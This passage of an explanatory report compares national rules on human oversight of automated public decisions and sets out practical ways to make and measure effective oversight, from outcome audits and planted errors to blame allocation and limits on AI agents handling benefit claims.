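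According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle but committed only to considering the legal framework and audit body. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that neither the legal framework nor the audit body had been established. It also described newer programmes in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is accurate, people can win an appeal and still not get a decision from a human.

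### Where the countries really differ

The table below compares the French positions with those of the other countries. Advisory bodies can't forbid anything, so for them the last column lists what they want the law to forbid.

| Position | What it protects | Where it requires control | What makes control real | What it forbids outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: CNIL's 2017 report | The interests of users and the community | Mainly the whole system | Regular questioning by everyone involved | No specific ban |
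| France: law on administrative decisions and Defender of Rights | People's ability to understand and challenge decisions | The system, and the case on appeal | A specific action by someone with authority and competence | Fully automated decisions that use sensitive data or a system that revises its own rules unchecked |
| France: CCNE and CNPEN on diagnosis | Patients and medical judgement | Every stage of care | A doctor who understands the result and can depart from it | No specific ban |
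| Germany: Data Ethics Commission | Dignity, self-determination and other basic values | The system, more strictly as potential harm grows | Outside approval and monitoring | Uses with unacceptable potential for harm |
| Germany: German Ethics Council | Human authorship and responsibility | The case and the system | Officials who form their own judgement, and effective rights to object | No fixed list |
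| Netherlands: AP | People facing significant decisions | The case, before the decision takes effect | Relevant facts, time, training and freedom to disagree | Significant decisions by machine alone, unless an exception in the GDPR applies |
| United Kingdom: 2025 Act and ICO | People facing significant decisions | The case, either beforehand or on request afterwards | A trained person who can change the result | Fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, unless an exception applies |
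| Australia: Royal Commission | People who depend on public services | The system, with a route to review | Clear law, published rules and independent audits | No specific ban |

Some of these differences are mainly in wording. The French "real influence", the Dutch "meaningful intervention" and the British "meaningful involvement" all exclude an official who confirms every result without looking at it. The Dutch and British regulators both use the phrase "token gesture". The German Ethics Council would probably say this official had lost authorship of the decision.

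The rules on when a decision may be fully automated differ in substance between countries. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, a public body generally needs a law that allows such decisions and provides safeguards. Germany's general administrative law also bars full automation of decisions that involve discretion, whereas the French rules contain no such exclusion. The new British rules permit automated decisions by default and rely more on people to object afterwards. This resembles the exchange discussed in France in 2017, but the British rules keep each person's right to challenge a decision and do not require collective review in place of the routine checks.

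For someone like Claire, the rules on appeals may matter most. A French administration is not allowed to rely on the algorithm alone to answer her challenge, and the ICO's draft requires a human review that can change the result. Under the Australian programmes described in The New Daily, a reviewer who agreed with her about the back pay would have to send her claim back to the system that had misread it.

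## How can an organisation make oversight effective, and check that it is?

An organisation makes oversight effective by giving overseers the power, knowledge, time and motive to correct a system. It checks this by counting the errors they catch, miss and introduce. National rules list most of what overseers need but leave much of the measuring to each organisation.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

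- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she can do about it.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and takes other people's interests into account.

An overseer without authority lacks causal power. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out in its 2025 paper on oversight that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A benefits office would create one if its officials could correct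 an income figure but the payroll feed overwrote the correction every night.

Other overseers have authority but not the knowledge to use it. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS reports that judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret its scores. Explanations don't reliably make up for this lack of knowledge. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

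Even a conscientious person can lose self-control when tired or bored. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, whose mind is bound to wander because so little happens. A reliable system makes this worse through what psychologists call "learned carelessness", in which people sensibly turn to other work after months without a problem.

Targets can undermine people's intentions even when nobody means harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, according to the EDPS, many employees passed debt notices without proper review because managers cared more about the number of notices than their accuracy. Duties can also conflict, as when a recruiter must invite only the best candidates but also correct unfairness in how a system ranks them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job and interface design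 and suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out ill will.

Because all four conditions are necessary, an office gains little by improving only one. For example, an official with training but no authority can't oversee a system effectively, and neither can one who has a stop button but has fallen asleep. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so an organisation has to design the job and then test it.

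### Designing the job

Before it plans any review, an organisation should decide whether to use an algorithm in the decision at all. For Green, this depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He judges trustworthiness by rigorous testing and transparency, and sets a higher standard when mistakes would do more harm.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
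|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit | Only people |

Green would also ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, no matter how accurate the algorithms become. His scheme works best when applied to single tasks. In Claire's housing benefit case, the office could automate adding up her regular income, because that takes little discretion, and leave people to judge whether a claimant meant to deceive the office, which takes a lot of it.

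The organisation then has to choose which cases reach a person. It can't leave this to the system, because the EDPS warns that a system may detect great uncertainty and still keep control unless its designers have built in a way to hand it over. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set contains only "award", the system decides, but if it also contains "refuse", a person does.

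However, that 95 per cent is an average over cases like those in the data used to set up the method. A payroll record that lists arrears as ordinary pay may look normal, so the system could give a wrong result for Claire with high confidence. The office therefore also needs simple triggers for review, such as a monthly income that has doubled or a note from the claimant, and it needs to review a random sample of the cases that set off no trigger.

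An official who records her own answer before seeing the machine's output can't anchor that answer on it. Green considers this one of the more promising ways to improve how people use algorithms. Recording an answer first also lets the office see how often the output changes officials' minds, and in which direction. But it takes about as long as deciding the case by hand, and Sterz and colleagues report that people accept a system less readily when they have to think first. An office might therefore reserve this step for refusals, or for one file in ten.

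The time allowed for each case should depend on what the reviewer has to do. Suppose an experienced official needs 12 minutes to compare a claimant's payslips with the system's figure. In six hours of review a day, she can check 30 files. An office that receives 600 refusals a day therefore needs 20 such officials. If it employs five and still wants every refusal reviewed, each file gets three minutes, which is too little time to check the payslips properly.

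In its 2026 checklist, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It also advises organisations to move staff between tasks and to test periodically how well they decide without the system. Such tests could reveal a loss of skill before a breakdown forces staff to work without the system.

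Staff who disagree with the system need protection. The EDPS reports that some local managers at the Polish employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An organisation can forbid reprisals and set out in advance who settles a disagreement between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-break procedure, with senior management as the last resort.

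High-stakes cases may need two reviewers. They can work in sequence, with the second checking the first's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing the other's answer. The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to administrative work that leaves time for reflection. Parallel review seems better for finding errors, though, because neither reviewer can defer to the other.

Some errors will survive all these checks, so people also need a way to appeal that takes little time or money. Claire's refusal letter should state the March income figure that counted against her, let her send in a payslip, and give a date by which a caseworker who took no part in the first decision will reply. The office should also treat each successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault. If 12 of April's 15 successful appeals mention back pay, it should search the other refusals for the same pattern, because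 many of those claimants will never complain.

### What override rates leave out

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect on reviewers' work, but it doesn't show by itself whether they are useful. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have trusted the system too much, or it may have been nearly always right.

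A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because officials may be carefully correcting a poor system's mistakes or stubbornly rejecting good recommendations. This is one reason Green objects to official guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight.

An outcome audit can distinguish these situations. Suppose officials review 10,000 of a system's decisions to award or refuse a benefit, and override 300. Experienced auditors decide those 300 cases afresh, without seeing either earlier answer, and find that the official was right in 180 and the system in 120. Review has therefore corrected 180 errors and introduced 120, leaving 60 fewer errors overall.

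The auditors also decide a random sample of 500 approved cases and find 15 errors, or 3 per cent. This suggests about 290 errors among the 9,700 approvals. The system therefore made roughly 470 errors, and the officials caught about 38 per cent of them. An office that audited only the overrides would know that review had helped, but not how many errors the officials had missed.

The auditors need better information than the system had. If they use the same payroll record, they will repeat the system's mistake about Claire and count the refusal of her claim as correct. They should also check both awards and refusals, as the EDPS recommends, and compare results for different groups of claimants.

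### Planted errors

An organisation can also test its overseers by planting errors it already knows about. In X-ray security screening, Threat Image Projection shows staff realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and staff learn at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, partly because attention declines when real errors are rare.

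Suppose the benefits office plants 100 wrong results and its reviewers catch 40. The best estimate of their detection rate is 40 per cent, but another 100 files would probably give a slightly different figure. If *p* is the share they catch and *n* is the number of planted errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

Here that is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.096, a margin of about ten percentage points either way. The plausible range is therefore roughly 30 to 50 per cent. To halve the margin, the office would have to plant four times as many errors.

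With numbers this small, managers can easily mistake chance for improvement. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors before a training course and 50 of 100 after it, the rise may be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points. Ranking individuals is even less reliable. Someone who catches four planted errors out of ten has a margin of about 30 points either way, so such a test can reveal a weakness in the office's arrangements but very little about one employee.

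Planted errors measure only whether reviewers catch mistakes, so the office must also include files with correct results and count how many the reviewers wrongly overturn. The planted errors should resemble real ones. If every planted file shows an income of zero, staff will learn to look for zeros, and the test will overstate their ability to notice back pay.

The EDPS advises organisations to use such exercises only where they won't harm anyone or make operators perform worse. A planted refusal must never reach a real claimant, so the office needs a reliable way to withdraw it if the reviewer lets it through. Using invented claimants would be safer, as long as staff can't tell they are invented.

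### Evidence before launch

Under the institutional oversight that Green proposes, an agency would first run quick, cheap laboratory tests on members of the public, which can reveal common ways of misusing an algorithm's advice. It would then test the practitioners who will do the work. The agency could put the algorithm into service only if these tests suggested that it would improve decisions and that people could do the oversight expected of them. After that, it would have to keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

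Green's proposal also requires democratic approval, and he offers Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the plan.

Such a process costs money and takes time, and Green accepts that it puts a heavier burden on agencies. Delay can also hurt people. If the tests take three months and a good system would have prevented 50 wrongful refusals a month, the delay leads to 150 wrongful refusals. If the system would instead have added 50 a month, and the office would have taken two years to notice, testing prevents 1,200. On these figures, the tests are worthwhile if the chance that the system is harmful is above about one in nine.

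A small council might still struggle to pay for them. Several councils that buy the same software could share the cost, as long as their reviewers have similar training and time. If a tool's decisions are low-stakes and easy to reverse, a short trial with close monitoring may be enough.

Johan Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, would have organisations plan for failures by the overseers as well as the machine. The EDPS summarises his argument for "institutionalised distrust", which comes from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by refusing to assume that officials are honest or competent, and by building in ways to check and replace them. Laux applies this idea to oversight through six principles:

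- Organisations justify in detail why they need a system and what they expect from it.
- Auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate.
- Several people or bodies take part in overseeing decisions.
- Each institution has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge public and private institutions in court.
- Organisations disclose how their oversight works, how it performed in tests and whether it relies on AI.

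These principles have drawbacks. When an auditor leaves after two years, the organisation loses her knowledge of the payroll feed, and adding a second reviewer means paying another salary. The EDPS also notes that institutionalised distrust may not work where an organisation's own norms are biased. For example, six reviewers who all believe their job is to save money may agree with one another. An ordinary benefits office should probably start by publishing its test results, because this costs little once the tests exist and lets outsiders question the results.

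### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly end up protecting a machine by taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The Defender of Rights raises the same concern about officials whose review is only a formality.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

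In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. The driver was partly to blame, as the EDPS reports that she was watching a television show on her phone. But Uber had asked her to sit through long uneventful periods and then take over in an instant, which people do badly.

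Safety rules can make this pattern more likely. Elish explains that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, although research shows that people handle such sudden handovers poorly. If regulators certify only the software, any failure in the handover will look like the pilot's fault. This is another reason to test a system together with the people who will oversee it.

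The first three conditions for effective oversight suggest a fairer way to assign responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that several people can be responsible for the same risk. If an office wrongly refuses Claire's benefit, it should therefore ask who could have prevented each part of the failure:

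| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The system treated one month's pay as typical | The managers who approved the rule |
| The supplier knew that back pay could distort the income figure but gave no warning | The supplier |
| The official had three minutes for a 12-minute check | The manager who set the workload |
| The official had enough time, saw the word "arrears" and confirmed the refusal anyway | The official |

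The office should name these people before the system goes into use, because after an accident people have a reason to shift the blame. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after a failure, which would cover both what the official did and why the procedures didn't stop the error. Green would still allow operators to be blamed, but less so if their employer had no evidence that they could do the task.

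Overseers may also feel less responsible when their choices make no difference. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings concern perceptions, not performance. Still, an office that wants its reviewers to take responsibility should give them decisions they can really change.

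### When an agent takes forty steps

AI agents make oversight harder because they can take many steps faster than anyone can follow. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps on each benefit claim and completes 1,000 claims an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 111 hours to check one hour's work. Yet if each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, about a third of the claims will contain at least one mistake.

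If the office asks an official only to approve the final letter, her job is much like the Uber driver's. The EDPS checklist has no section on agents, but its advice on workload, traceable decisions and the power to stop a system still applies. People can limit what the agent may do and check its work before it affects anyone, instead of trying to follow every step.

For example, the office could let the agent read payroll records and draft letters but not send a refusal or change a claimant's bank details. Awards could go out immediately, while refusals waited for an official with access to the payslips. A person would then keep causal power over refusals however fast the agent worked. If refusals queued up faster than officials could review them, managers would have to slow the agent down or hire more reviewers, because cutting the time spent on each file would remove the protection that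 the queue was meant to provide.

The office also needs automatic limits, because a general fault can spread before anyone notices it. Suppose the agent normally refuses 100 claims an hour, and a payroll fault raises this to 200. If nobody intervenes for 12 hours, the agent will issue 1,200 extra refusals. If separate software halts it after 150 refusals in any hour, it will stop after about 45 minutes, with around 75 extra refusals. An official can then investigate, find any claims the agent left half finished and decide whether to restart it.

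To check a refusal quickly, the official needs a record that links the income figure to the payslip or payroll entry behind it. The software around the agent should create this record automatically, because the agent's own account of what it did could contain the same mistake as its work.

A second AI system could check far more steps than any official. Under Laux's principle of transparency, the office would have to disclose that it used AI for oversight and which data and methods that involved. It would also have to test the second system. If both systems learned from similar data, both might classify back pay as regular income. The office could put 100 files containing back pay through a test copy of the whole process and count how many errors got past the agent, the checking system and the official.

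The office may need to retest the agent with each new version. The EDPS advises organisations to reconsider their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. A supplier that replaces its model every few weeks could create a lot of work for the office. The contract should require notice of changes and let the office keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

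An official who sees only finished letters can't fairly be blamed for a mistake at step 23. The people who chose the agent's permissions, set its limits and decided how many reviewers to employ had more power to prevent it, so they should answer for those choices. If the necessary tests and reviewers would cost more than having officials decide claims with the help of an ordinary program, the office has a good reason not to use an agent for this work.
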